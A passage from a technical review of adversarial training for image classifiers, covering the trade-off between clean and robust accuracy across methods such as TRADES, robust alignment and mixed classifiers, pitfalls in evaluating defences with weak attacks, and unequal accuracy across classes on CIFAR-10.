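| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% |
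| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 32.65% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

As β rises from 0.1 to 1, robust accuracy gains more than four points for each point of clean accuracy lost. Between 1 and 5 the gain and loss are nearly equal, and the last step lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points while raising robust accuracy by 0.4. The boundary error keeps falling, but new clean errors cancel most of the benefit. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising β over the same range lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65%.

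TRADES is less clearly an improvement on plain adversarial training. In Zhang and colleagues' own comparison, a wide network trained using TRADES with β = 1 reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, against 87.30% and 47.04% for the model of Mądry and colleagues. But Rice and colleagues later showed that much of the advantage of TRADES came from stopping training near the peak of robust accuracy. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with each method and kept the checkpoint that did best under PGD. Plain adversarial training reached 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while TRADES with β = 6 reached 79.67% and 47.62%. TRADES was therefore 3.3 points lower in clean accuracy and 0.9 points higher in robust accuracy, which is a different balance but not obviously a better one.

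### Telling a better frontier from a move along the old one

Changing β in TRADES changes both its clean and its robust accuracy, so a fair comparison tests a new method against TRADES across the range of β. The new method improves the trade-off if TRADES cannot match it on both measures at any value of β. Beating TRADES on both measures at a single value is weaker evidence, because TRADES might do better at another.

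Some papers combine the two scores into one number, which makes the problem worse. In the table above, the plain average of clean and robust accuracy rises from 58.9 at β = 0.1 to 66.7 at β = 3, although the method is the same throughout. Another popular choice is the harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{2 \times \text{clean accuracy} \times \text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy} + \text{robust accuracy}}$$

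The harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy is low whenever either score is low. It peaks at β = 4, while the other summary is best at a different setting. The harmonic mean is 3.5 points higher at β = 4 than at β = 1. Two papers from 2026, discussed below, present gains of less than one point on this measure as evidence of progress.

Any method should also do better than picking at random, for each image, between a standard model and a robust one. Random picking gives an expected clean accuracy equal to a weighted average of the two models' clean accuracies, and an expected robust accuracy at least as high as the same weighted average of their robust accuracies.

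The data, architecture, ε, attack, rule for choosing a checkpoint and any weight averaging also have to stay fixed. In the CIFAR-10 results of *Robust Alignment*, scores for the same method typically varied by 0.2 to 0.4 points between runs, so smaller differences between methods could be due to chance.

### Gentler perturbations and different targets

Plain adversarial training uses the most harmful perturbation it can find for every image. Friendly adversarial training, proposed in 2020, stops the search early:

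1. Start PGD on the image as usual.
2. After each move, check whether the network now misclassifies the perturbed image.
3. Once it does, stop, or allow a small fixed number of further moves.
4. Train on the result with the correct label.

An image near the boundary therefore gets a small perturbation, and an image far from it gets a large one. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, compared this with other methods on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack at 8/255. Each cell gives clean and then robust accuracy:

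| Training | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-32-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 84.32% / 44.37% | 87.32% / 46.11% |
| Average of clean and adversarial loss | 87.34% / 40.06% | 89.27% / 44.81% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 87.88% / 40.32% | 87.20% / 49.81% |
| Friendly adversarial | 87.72% / 43.14% | 89.65% / 44.73% |

With the smaller network, friendly training has almost the same clean accuracy as TRADES and is 2.8 points more robust, which looks like a real improvement over TRADES at that setting. With the wide network, the advantage disappears. Averaging the clean and adversarial losses gives nearly the same scores as friendly training. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, friendly training has 1.6 points more clean accuracy than plain adversarial training but 3.9 points less robust accuracy.

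Helper-based adversarial training, which Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli proposed in 2021, keeps the full perturbation and adds a further example. Its inventors argued that adversarial training pushes the boundary much further from the images than the budget requires, at the expense of clean accuracy. Each step of their method works as follows:

1. Find the usual perturbation r for an image x.
2. Make a helper example by going twice as far, to x + 2r.
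3. Label the helper with the answer that a separate, standard network gives for x + r.
4. Train on the clean image, on the difference between the outputs for x and x + r, and on the helper with its new label.

Where the standard network predicts a different class, the helper keeps the boundary from moving far beyond ε. *Robust Alignment* reports 59.19% clean and 23.75% robust accuracy for this method with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, compared with 56.56% and 25.02% for plain adversarial training. The figures for helper-based training come from earlier papers with their own training recipes, so they only suggest a shift towards clean accuracy.

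Both methods treat images near the boundary more gently. Other researchers have instead given those images extra weight, reasoning that they determine where the boundary goes. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues tested how much these images matter. They first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the usual budget of 8/255, leaving misclassified images unperturbed. They counted a correctly classified training image as a boundary image if a perturbation of 0.8/255, a tenth of the budget, could change the network's answer. They then repeated the training with smaller perturbations for one group of images at a time.

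Reducing the perturbation of the boundary images to 0.8/255, or to zero, made almost no difference to robust accuracy, and a suitably small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbation of all the other images instead made the network much less robust.

Wang, Ye and colleagues conclude that full perturbations of boundary images act as noise, complicating the boundary without teaching the network anything useful. A simpler explanation may be that if a change of 0.8/255 can alter the network's prediction for an image, the network has little chance of classifying that image correctly after a change ten times as large. Leaving such images unprotected hardly lowers robust accuracy, whereas trying to protect them can bend the boundary and cause mistakes on clean images nearby. Under either explanation, part of the loss in clean accuracy brings no gain in robustness, so a better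 training method could avoid it.

They also propose a new goal, which they call robust alignment. Let h(x) be the output of any layer of the network for an image x, and Δ the adversarial perturbation. For every μ between 0 and 1, the goal is

$$h(x+\mu\Delta) - h(x) = \mu\,\big(h(x+\Delta) - h(x)\big)$$

so a half-strength perturbation should move the network's internal representation half as far. The predicted class still has to stay the same, but the representation may change. Their training method approximates this goal:

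1. Attack each image with a tenth of the budget to find the boundary images.
2. Train on boundary images at this reduced strength and on the others at full strength.
3. Make two randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image, attack both and blend the attacked copies in a random proportion.
4. Penalise the network if its output for the blend differs from the same blend of its outputs for the two clean copies.

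The table gives averages over three runs for a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Consistency training, an earlier method, penalises differences between the network's outputs for two attacked copies of the same image. It does not blend the copies or treat boundary images separately.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean / robust | CIFAR-100, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 82.92% / 46.74% | 56.56% / 25.02% |
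| Consistency | 83.42% / 47.72% | 58.53% / 25.39% |
| Robust alignment | 83.69% / 47.94% | 58.53% / 25.65% |

Robust alignment gives higher clean and robust accuracy than plain adversarial training on both datasets, and than TRADES with β = 6 on CIFAR-10. However, consistency training already gave most of the gain, and the improvement robust alignment adds is about as large as the variation between runs. It does seem to improve results when combined with other methods. When Wang, Ye and colleagues added it to ReBAT, a recent method that also averages weights, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 82.09% to 82.76% and robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%.

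### Separating clean and adversarial learning

A single set of weights may not work well for both clean and attacked images because their statistics differ. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature by its mean and spread over the current batch. If a batch mixes clean and attacked images, the mean and spread match neither kind. AdvProp, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives the network two sets of normalisation layers. Clean images pass through one set and attacked images through the other, while all other weights are trained on both. At test time the network uses only the clean set.

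On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large standard network, by 0.7 points. Adversarial examples can therefore improve clean accuracy when they don't disturb the network's normalisation. But the resulting network is not both accurate and robust. It is deployed with the normalisation layers trained on clean images, so an attack only has to work against those. Using the layers trained on adversarial images would make the network more robust but lose the extra accuracy, and nobody can tell in advance which images need them.

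*Generalist++* separates the learning completely and then merges the results:

1. Create two networks with the same architecture. Train one on clean images and the other on PGD examples, each with its own learning rate and other settings.
2. After every update, blend a small share of both networks' weights into a third network, which keeps 99.9% of its previous weights.
3. Let the first two networks train separately for 75 of the 120 epochs.
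4. From then on, periodically replace the weights of both with those of the third, and continue training.

The third network is the final classifier, so it is no larger than an ordinary one. The periodic replacement keeps the two learners similar, which matters because averaging the weights of two very different networks usually gives a useless one. Wang, Mo and colleagues prove that the merged network does well if each learner does well at its own task, but they assume convex losses, which deep networks don't have.

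In the CIFAR-10 comparison above, the merged ResNet-18 reached 89.09% clean and 46.07% robust accuracy, better than all four other methods on both measures. The merged wide network reached 91.03% and 52.91%, the highest scores in the table. The gains over plain adversarial training were smaller on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 improved by 1.5 points in clean accuracy and 0.9 points in robust accuracy. A version with a third learner, trained on ℓ2 attacks, raised accuracy under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 from 56.99% to 63.40%, but its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks was slightly lower than that of plain adversarial training.

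Part of the ResNet-18 result may come from weight averaging, which the method includes and plain adversarial training does not. *Robust Alignment* lists 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy for plain adversarial training with averaged weights on a very similar network. The merged network's clean accuracy is 5.6 points higher than that and its robust accuracy 3.8 points lower, so it could be trading robustness for clean accuracy without improving the balance between them. The evidence is stronger for wide networks, where the merged network also beats the stronger baselines in *Robust Alignment*. Those baselines reach at most 87.49% clean and 51.88% robust accuracy, although they lack weight averaging and the architectures differ slightly.

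Another way to separate the two tasks is to give a network two teachers. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, trained a student network to reproduce a standard teacher's probabilities on clean images and an adversarially trained teacher's probabilities on attacked ones. In one version, the student also imitated the internal features of both teachers. They compared this version with a student that had only the robust teacher, in two training set-ups:

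| Set-up | Robust teacher only, clean / robust | Both teachers, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty on all parameters, 10-step PGD | 83.25% / 51.81% | 84.02% / 51.89% |
| Weight penalty on some parameters, 20-step PGD | 83.62% / 51.78% | 84.38% / 51.39% |

In the first set-up, clean and robust accuracy both rise, though the 0.08-point gain in robust accuracy could easily be chance. In the second, clean accuracy rises by 0.8 points and robust accuracy falls by 0.4. Takahashi and colleagues compare each method in its better set-up and report a harmonic mean of 64.16 with both teachers and 63.96 with one. Such a small difference is weak evidence that the second teacher improves the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

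If robustness depended on only a small part of a network, adversarial training could change that part and leave the rest alone. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) tested this idea on vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet. They ran one epoch of adversarial training to find the weights with the largest gradients, then trained only those weights, fewer than 5% of the total. Compared with training all the weights of their ViT-B model on CIFAR-10, sparse training lowered clean accuracy from 85.04% to 82.55% and raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.16% to 41.61%. On two other transformers, sparse training was worse on both measures.

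With the TRADES loss, clean accuracy rose from 86.24% to 87.00% and robust accuracy fell from 41.38% to 41.04%, the reverse of the previous result. The main benefit of sparse training is lower memory use, and according to the paper, the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy remains.

Freezing most of the network doesn't protect clean accuracy, apparently because the weights that matter most for robustness are also essential for ordinary classification. In a further experiment, Wang, Ding and Wang took the fully trained model and set the 5% of weights with the largest adversarial gradients to zero. Robust accuracy under PGD fell from 43.60% to 3.70%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.04% to 29.82%. Removing a random 5% lowered each by only a few points.

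### Combining two classifiers at test time

Mixed classifiers avoid the conflict during training by keeping a standard and a robust network and combining their answers. If g and h are the probabilities that the standard and the robust network give to class i, the mixed classifier uses

$$(1-\alpha)\,g_i(x) + \alpha\,h_i(x)$$

and picks the class with the highest result. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, work out when this resists an attack. At worst, the attacker makes the standard network completely certain of a wrong class, which puts the correct class behind by 1 − α. The robust network makes up for this if its probability for the correct class exceeds that of every other class by at least

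$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

For α below one half, this margin would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so the robust network needs at least half the weight. The formula mixes probabilities because raw scores have no upper limit, and an attacker could inflate the standard network's score until it outweighed the robust network's.

With α = 0.75, the required margin is one third. The table follows two invented photographs of a cat:

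| Photograph | Standard network | Robust network | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | cat 1.00 | dog 0.45, cat 0.40 | cat 0.55, dog 0.34 |
| Attacked | dog 1.00 | cat 0.70, dog 0.20 | cat 0.53, dog 0.40 |

On the clean photograph, the robust network gives a wrong answer with low confidence, so the standard network's correct answer prevails. On the attacked one, the robust network gives the right answer by a wide enough margin to override the standard network. The method therefore works only if robust networks are much more confident when they are right, even under attack, than when they are wrong on clean images. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this pattern in a range of published robust models. Standard networks show the reverse pattern and are often almost certain of their wrong answers under attack.

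Adaptive smoothing, the method from 2023, chooses α separately for each image. A third network, adapted from a detector of adversarial examples, raises α if the image looks attacked. Bai, Anderson and colleagues prove that some rule for choosing α makes the mixture right whenever either network is right, as long as no point lies within ε of two images with different labels. The rule in the proof depends on knowing whether the standard network is correct, so the proof doesn't provide a rule that can be used in practice.

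Their mixture reached 85.21% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 38.72% under AutoAttack at 8/255, while the WideResNet-70-16 trained on generated images in 2023 had 75.22% and 42.66%. The mixture's clean accuracy was therefore ten points higher and its robust accuracy four points lower. Choosing at random between a standard network and the WideResNet would lose far more robustness for the same gain. Even if the standard network classified every clean image correctly, it would have to be chosen 40% of the time to reach 85.21%, and robust accuracy would then be about 25%.

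MixedNUTS needs no third network. It converts the standard network's output to 1 for its top class and 0 for the rest. This gives more weight to the network's correct answers on clean images but adds little to its wrong answers under attack, whose confidence is already close to 1. The mixture then chooses the standard network's top class unless the robust network's output for another class exceeds its output for that class by more than (1 − α)/α. MixedNUTS also passes the robust network's scores through a curve with three adjustable parameters, which widens the gap between confident and uncertain predictions. A search sets these parameters and α to maximise clean accuracy while keeping robust accuracy above a chosen level.

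On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS's clean accuracy was 7.86 points higher than that of the best robust model that did not mix classifiers, and its robust accuracy was 0.87 points lower. Of the methods in this section, mixing comes closest to eliminating the loss of clean accuracy. But the comparison doesn't control for data or model size. A mixture runs two networks on every image, and its standard network can be trained on much larger datasets, such as the 21,000-class version of ImageNet, than those used to train most robust networks.

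### When a defence confuses the attack

Mixtures are also awkward to attack, which makes their robust accuracy harder to measure. The step in MixedNUTS that turns probabilities into ones and zeros leaves PGD with no gradient to follow through the standard network, so Bai, Zhou and colleagues had to design attacks that work around it. Adaptive smoothing has a related problem, because standard attacks convert raw scores into probabilities. If the model already outputs probabilities, the conversion happens twice, which can flatten the gradient. Bai, Anderson and colleagues therefore take the logarithm of the mixed probabilities, which restores usable scores without changing the model's prediction.

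They also tested attackers with increasing knowledge of the system. The weakest used PGD without access to the third network, and the strongest used a version of AutoAttack with an extra component meant to lower α. The third network resisted the kinds of attack used in its training. Other kinds might still succeed, and researchers have broken earlier detectors of adversarial examples by attacking the detector and the classifier together.

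A weak attack can make a bad trade look like progress, even when the model hides nothing. Zhang and colleagues tested two of their TRADES models with several attacks at the same budget:

| Attack | Accuracy, β = 1 | Accuracy, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.64% | 84.92% |
| L-BFGS | 84.41% | 81.58% |
| DeepFool | 59.10% | 61.38% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.14% | 56.61% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 48.90% | 56.43% |

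The L-BFGS attack fails so often that its results mostly reflect clean accuracy. The model with β = 1 has higher accuracy than the model with β = 6 both on clean images and under L-BFGS, so with that attack alone there would seem to be no trade-off. Under PGD, the model with β = 6 is more than seven points ahead. A defence that disrupts PGD would make PGD results misleading in the same way, even though PGD is the stronger attack. Zhang and colleagues list five CIFAR-10 defences that relied on hidden gradients, and better attacks cut the defences' accuracy to between 0% and 15%.

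Testing only with PGD can overstate how well a method performs relative to plain adversarial training. In *Robust Alignment*, a ResNet-18 trained with MART had five points less clean accuracy than one trained with plain adversarial training. Its robust accuracy was 1.8 points higher under ten-step PGD, at 53.61%, but no higher under AutoAttack, where MART scored 46.70% and plain adversarial training 46.74%. In *Generalist++*, the robust accuracy of SCORE, which replaces the divergence in TRADES with a squared error, fell from 42.73% under PGD to 32.70% under AutoAttack, while that of plain adversarial training fell only from 48.29% to 44.37%.

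Some results show that an attack overestimates robust accuracy, even without a stronger attack for comparison. Teymourian and colleagues note that after catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under the one-step attack used in training can exceed clean accuracy, which is impossible for true robust accuracy. When they varied the size of the one-step attack on a network trained at 8/255, its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with ε. A measured rise means that the attack is missing perturbations that would fool the network.

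## Unequal accuracy across classes

Clean and robust accuracy are averages over all test images, so they can hide large differences between classes. A network that classifies 85% of CIFAR-10 images correctly might do equally well on all ten classes, or it might classify nearly every car correctly but often get cats wrong.

Let $a_k$ be the accuracy on test images of class k, with or without an attack. Class-wise disparity is the difference between these accuracies. Its simplest measure is the range:

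$$\text{disparity} = \max_k a_k - \min_k a_k, \qquad \text{worst-class accuracy} = \min_k a_k$$

The classes are labels such as "cat" and "car", not groups of people. Papers on the subject often use the word "fairness", but a network that is equally accurate on every label could still work better for men than for women.

*DAFA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports typical figures for a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was 82.0% on average and 65.7% for the worst class. Under a strong attack, average accuracy was 49.8% and worst-class accuracy 21.3%. Worst-class figures are noisier because they depend on fewer images. Here they varied by more than a percentage point between trained networks, while the averages varied by at most 0.2 points. On CIFAR-100, worst-class robust accuracy was 1.3%, or one or two of the 100 test images in a class.

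### Cats and cars

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255. The network misclassified 32.8% of cat images without an attack and 82.4% under attack. For cars, the error rates were 6.1% and 34.3%, and the averages over all classes were 15.5% and 56.4%. A more detailed table in the paper puts the cat errors slightly higher and includes a network with standard training:

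| Class | Clean error, standard training | Clean error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Truck | 4.3% | 9.5% | 42.3% |
| Horse | 5.2% | 9.8% | 47.0% |
| Plane | 4.0% | 11.7% | 44.9% |
| Frog | 5.1% | 12.6% | 51.5% |
| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 74.7% |
| Bird | 6.4% | 23.3% | 68.4% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
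| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |

The standard network misclassified every image under attack, so its accuracy did not differ between classes because it was zero for all of them.

On clean images, adversarial training widened the gap in error between cats and cars from 9.5 percentage points to 28.7. Xu and colleagues call the differences between classes under standard training negligible, with errors of roughly 7 ± 5%, but the standard network's error on cats was already 6.3 times its error on cars. After adversarial training the ratio was 5.7, because both errors had roughly tripled. Adversarial training added about 235 mistakes per thousand cat images and 43 per thousand car images, but multiplying every class's error by three would have had about the same effect.

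Horses and deer had similar errors under standard training, but adversarial training raised the error to 9.8% for horses and 20.8% for deer, so it does not multiply every class's error by the same factor. Among images that the adversarially trained network classified correctly without an attack, it remained correct under attack for 70% of cars, 46% of dogs, 32% of deer and 27% of cats. Deer were easier than dogs on clean images but harder under attack, so the classes rank differently on the two measures.

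### How widely the pattern holds

Xu and colleagues found similar disparities with a wider network, with ℓ2 attacks and with randomised smoothing, a defence that adds noise to inputs and provides a proof of robustness. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, adversarial training raised the clean error from 6.1% to 19.8% on the digit 8, but only from 2.7% to 6.2% on the digit 1. The disparities also appeared with TRADES, whose worst-class error on CIFAR-10 with β = 6 was 39.1% on clean images and 77.6% under attack.

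Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, asked whether different networks do badly on the same classes. For each network, they listed how far each class's accuracy was above or below the average. They then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and near 0 when they are unrelated.

| What varied | Dataset | Cosine similarity |
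|---|---|---|
| Architecture | MNIST | 0.64 |
| Architecture | SVHN | about 0.84 on average |
| Architecture | CIFAR-10 | above 0.93 |
| Architecture | CIFAR-100 | above 0.83 |
| Architecture | ImageNet | above 0.88 |
| Optimiser, learning-rate schedule or weight penalty | CIFAR-10 | above 0.97 |

Most of this evidence comes from standard training, so it shows that the ranking of classes is stable, not that adversarial training always widens the gaps. For adversarial training, Benz and colleagues compared five ImageNet networks and found similarities above 0.92 between their lists. They also found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had trouble with much the same classes as a standard one, but with larger differences between classes. On CIFAR-10, the worst class's clean accuracy was about 9 points below average after standard training and about 30 points below after adversarial training.

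Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, compared 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, all built to resist ℓ2 attacks. They scored each image without running attacks, based on how much more confident the model was in the correct class than in the runner-up. This margin gives a lower bound on the perturbation needed to change the model's answer. Cats had the lowest average score in 13 models and dogs in the other four. Cars had the highest in ten models.

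Shah and colleagues also report that models with higher overall scores have larger gaps between their best and worst classes, which they interpret as a tension between robustness and fairness. Their own figures allow the opposite reading, because the most robust models were the most equal relative to their average scores, even though their absolute gaps were among the larger ones. The Gini coefficient, which measures this relative inequality and is zero when all classes score the same, was between 0.105 and 0.142 for the five models with the highest overall scores and between 0.177 and 0.327 for the other twelve. The scores also rise with a model's confidence, so they are only a rough guide to accuracy under attack.

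### Two classes and one threshold

Xu and colleagues noted that a larger disparity between classes could be a by-product of lower average accuracy. They responded with a model in which adversarial training widens the disparity while average clean accuracy hardly changes. The model has two equally common Gaussian classes, one more spread out than the other, and can be illustrated with a single feature.

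The narrow class has mean −3 and standard deviation 1, and the wide class has mean +3 and standard deviation 2. The classifier assigns every input above a threshold to the wide class. The average error is lowest when the threshold is where the two bell curves cross, at about −0.78. The wide class is harder because more of its inputs fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

An attacker with ε = 1 moves every input one unit towards the other class, which has the same effect as moving the means to −2 and +2. The curves now cross at about −0.34, which is the best threshold against this attack.

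| Threshold | Clean error, narrow class | Clean error, wide class | Error under attack, narrow class | Error under attack, wide class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.78 (best standard) | 1.3% | 3.0% | 11.0% | 8.3% |
| −0.34 (best robust) | 0.4% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 12.1% |

One unit is a full standard deviation for the narrow class but only half of one for the wide class, so at the standard threshold the attack does more damage to the narrow class. Moving the threshold to the right protects more inputs of the narrow class than it misclassifies from the wide class, and the average error under attack falls from 9.6% to 8.5%. Without an attacker, the narrow class doesn't need this protection, but the new threshold still misclassifies more of the wide class. The average clean error rises only from 2.1% to 2.6%, but the gap between the two classes' error rates more than doubles.

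The threshold of −0.34 gives the lowest possible average error under attack, even for someone who knows both distributions exactly. The disparity between the classes therefore follows from the decision to minimise an average, not from scarce data or a poor training algorithm. A threshold of −0.67 would give both classes the same error under attack, 9.1%, but would raise the average error by 0.6 points.

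Xu and colleagues prove that the best robust linear classifier has a higher clean error on the wide class than the best standard one, and a lower clean error on the narrow class. This holds for any number of equally informative features, provided that ε is smaller than the distance of each mean from zero.

The model differs in that respect from real networks, where adversarial training raised the clean error of all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Xu and colleagues remove this difference by adding weak features like those Tsipras and colleagues studied. Suppose that each input in the example has 28 further features, with class means of −0.5 and +0.5 and the same spreads as before. The best standard classifier uses them all, with errors of 0.2% on the narrow class and 0.5% on the wide one. An attacker with ε = 1 can overwrite every weak feature, so the best robust classifier ignores them and returns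 to the threshold of −0.34. Its clean errors are again 0.4% and 4.7%, so both classes now lose accuracy, and the harder, wide class loses much more.

### Larger perturbation budgets

In the single-feature example, a budget of 2 moves the best robust threshold to 0.24. The wide class's clean error then rises to 8.4%, while the narrow class's falls below 0.1%.

Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, looked for the same effect in real networks. They trained on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255 and measured the variance of robust accuracy across classes. With every network and attack they tried, a larger training budget raised both the average robust accuracy and the variance. The table gives robust accuracy for a ResNet-50 under a one-step attack of 16/255:

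| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average of all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

Training against larger perturbations made the network more accurate on attacked images of ships and less accurate on attacked images of cats. This is stronger evidence of redistribution between classes than a growing gap alone, because accuracy on cats fell while the average rose.

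However, a one-step attack is weak, and the results under 20-step PGD are less clear. Under PGD at 16/255, the average robust accuracy of the same networks rose from 3.3% to 23.9%, and the standard deviation across classes rose from about 3 points to 12. The standard deviation had to be small at first, because classes can't differ much when a network fails on nearly every image. Relative to the average, it shrank. Ma and colleagues also tested only at 16/255 and 20/255, at least twice the usual budget of 8/255, so their results don't show how strong the effect is at that budget.

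Their theory is less secure than their experiments. One theorem states that, for two Gaussian classes labelled +1 and −1, the variance of robust accuracy always rises with the training budget if class −1 has at least as large a standard deviation as class +1. That condition only determines which class gets which label, so the theorem should cover the single-feature example, but it fails there. With the attack fixed at 1, standard training leaves the narrow class almost three points behind the wide one. As the training budget grows, the gap shrinks to zero at about 0.3, then reopens with the wide class behind, reaching seven points at a budget of 1. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, found a gap in the proof of a related theorem that adversarial training always produces a larger variance than standard training.

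### When one class is rarer

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so class imbalance cannot explain the results for cats and cars. Many real datasets are unbalanced, though, and Hu and colleagues show that robustness can make the effects of imbalance much worse. They studied two Gaussian classes with the same spread, one R times as common as the other. Assuming unlimited data, they compared the clean errors of the best standard and best robust linear classifiers.

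One of their examples has four strong features with means of ±1 and 48 weak ones with means of ±0.5, all with standard deviation 1. The budget is 0.75, and R is about 7.4.

| Classifier | Either class, if equally common | Common class, R = 7.4 | Rare class, R = 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard | 0.003% | 0.001% | 0.009% |
| Best robust | 2.3% | 0.003% | 50% |

The robust classifier does not use the weak features, which raises the error of both classes to 2.3% even when they are equally common. When one class is rarer, the threshold shifts towards it, and robustness also makes that shift much larger.

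The reason is that a classifier weighs the evidence in the features against the knowledge that one class is more common. If the means are D standard deviations apart along the direction the classifier uses, the best threshold lies at a distance of

$$\frac{\log R}{D}$$

from the midpoint, on the rare class's side. The attacker brings the classes closer together, which reduces D and increases the shift. In the example, D falls from 8 to 1 and the shift grows from 0.25 to 2. The mean of the rare class is itself 2 from the midpoint, so half of that class ends up on the wrong side. Hu and colleagues prove that for Gaussian classes with R above 1, the best robust classifier always has a larger gap in clean accuracy than the best standard one.

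The conclusion changes for heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are much more common. Hu and colleagues analysed the Cauchy distribution, whose density far from the centre shrinks only as the inverse square of the distance. The best threshold is roughly where the squared distances to the two centres have the ratio R. For R = 4, the threshold is about twice as far from the common class's centre as from the rare class's, however far apart the centres are. Its shift from the midpoint therefore shrinks when an attacker brings the classes closer together.

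With a single feature, centres at −5 and +5, a scale of 1, R = 4 and ε = 1, robustness moves the best threshold from 1.74 to 1.43. The rare class's clean error falls from 9.5% to 8.7% and the common class's rises from 4.7% to 4.9%, so the disparity shrinks. Hu and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the centres are far enough apart for the given R and ε. But if R is at least 2 + 4D², where D is now the largest difference between the centres in any feature, the standard and robust classifiers both assign every input to the common class, and the disparity is 100 points for each.

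Hu and colleagues also trained classifiers on pairs of classes of real images, with R up to 10. On MNIST, adversarial training increased the disparity, and the increase grew with R, as in the Gaussian theory. On CIFAR-10 cats and dogs, the increase almost disappeared at R = 5 and R = 10, because even the standard classifier was wrong about nearly every image of the rare class. They suggest that CIFAR-10 images are distributed more like the heavy-tailed case. They found no sign that too little data or too small a network was responsible, but their network had only two layers, and a modern one might misclassify fewer images of the rare class.

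### Hard classes or similar classes?

In Xu and colleagues' model, a class is hard because its inputs vary a lot. Cats may instead be hard because CIFAR-10 also contains dogs. Lee and colleagues argue for this explanation, as do Benz and colleagues.

Similarity between classes can create a disparity even when no class is harder in itself. For example, three equally common classes with means −4, 0 and +4 and standard deviation 1 are best separated by thresholds at −2 and +2. The outer classes each have an error of 2.3%, and the middle class, which has a neighbour on both sides, has an error of 4.6%. An attack with ε = 1 raises these errors to 15.9% and 31.7%, so the gap grows from about 2 points to 16. The best robust thresholds are still −2 and +2, so making this classifier robust doesn't reduce the middle class's clean accuracy. Similarity can therefore explain the growing disparity on clean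 images only if adversarial training also removes clues that separate similar classes. This is plausible, because the features that distinguish a cat from a dog are probably finer, and easier to overwrite, than those that distinguish a cat from a truck.

In the clearest test, Lee and colleagues trained one robust classifier on cats and four other kinds of animal, and another on the same cat images and the four kinds of vehicle. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes when the others were animals, and the highest when the others were vehicles. If cats were hard only because their images vary so much, they should have been hard in both tasks.

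In two studies, networks also tended to confuse similar classes. The TRADES network that Lee and colleagues examined labelled most misclassified cats as similar classes, most often dogs. On CIFAR-100, which groups its classes into families such as "people" and "reptiles", Benz and colleagues found that a network confused different kinds of people with one another but almost never with reptiles.

The two explanations also predict different patterns of mistakes. If unequal spread is the cause, one class should be mistaken for the other more often than the reverse. In the two-class example, the robust threshold misclassifies 4.7% of the wide class and only 0.4% of the narrow one. Similarity between classes should produce mistakes about equally in both directions. Benz and colleagues' table of mistakes on CIFAR-10 is nearly symmetric, with cats mistaken for dogs about as often as dogs for cats.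 But the network appears to have had standard training, so the same table for an adversarially trained network would be a better test.

Lee and colleagues also compared the two explanations across the ten classes. Robust accuracy rose with a class's average distance from the other classes and showed no clear relation to the variance within the class. This evidence is partly circular because they measured the distances inside the trained network, and a network that confuses cats with dogs will tend to place them close together.

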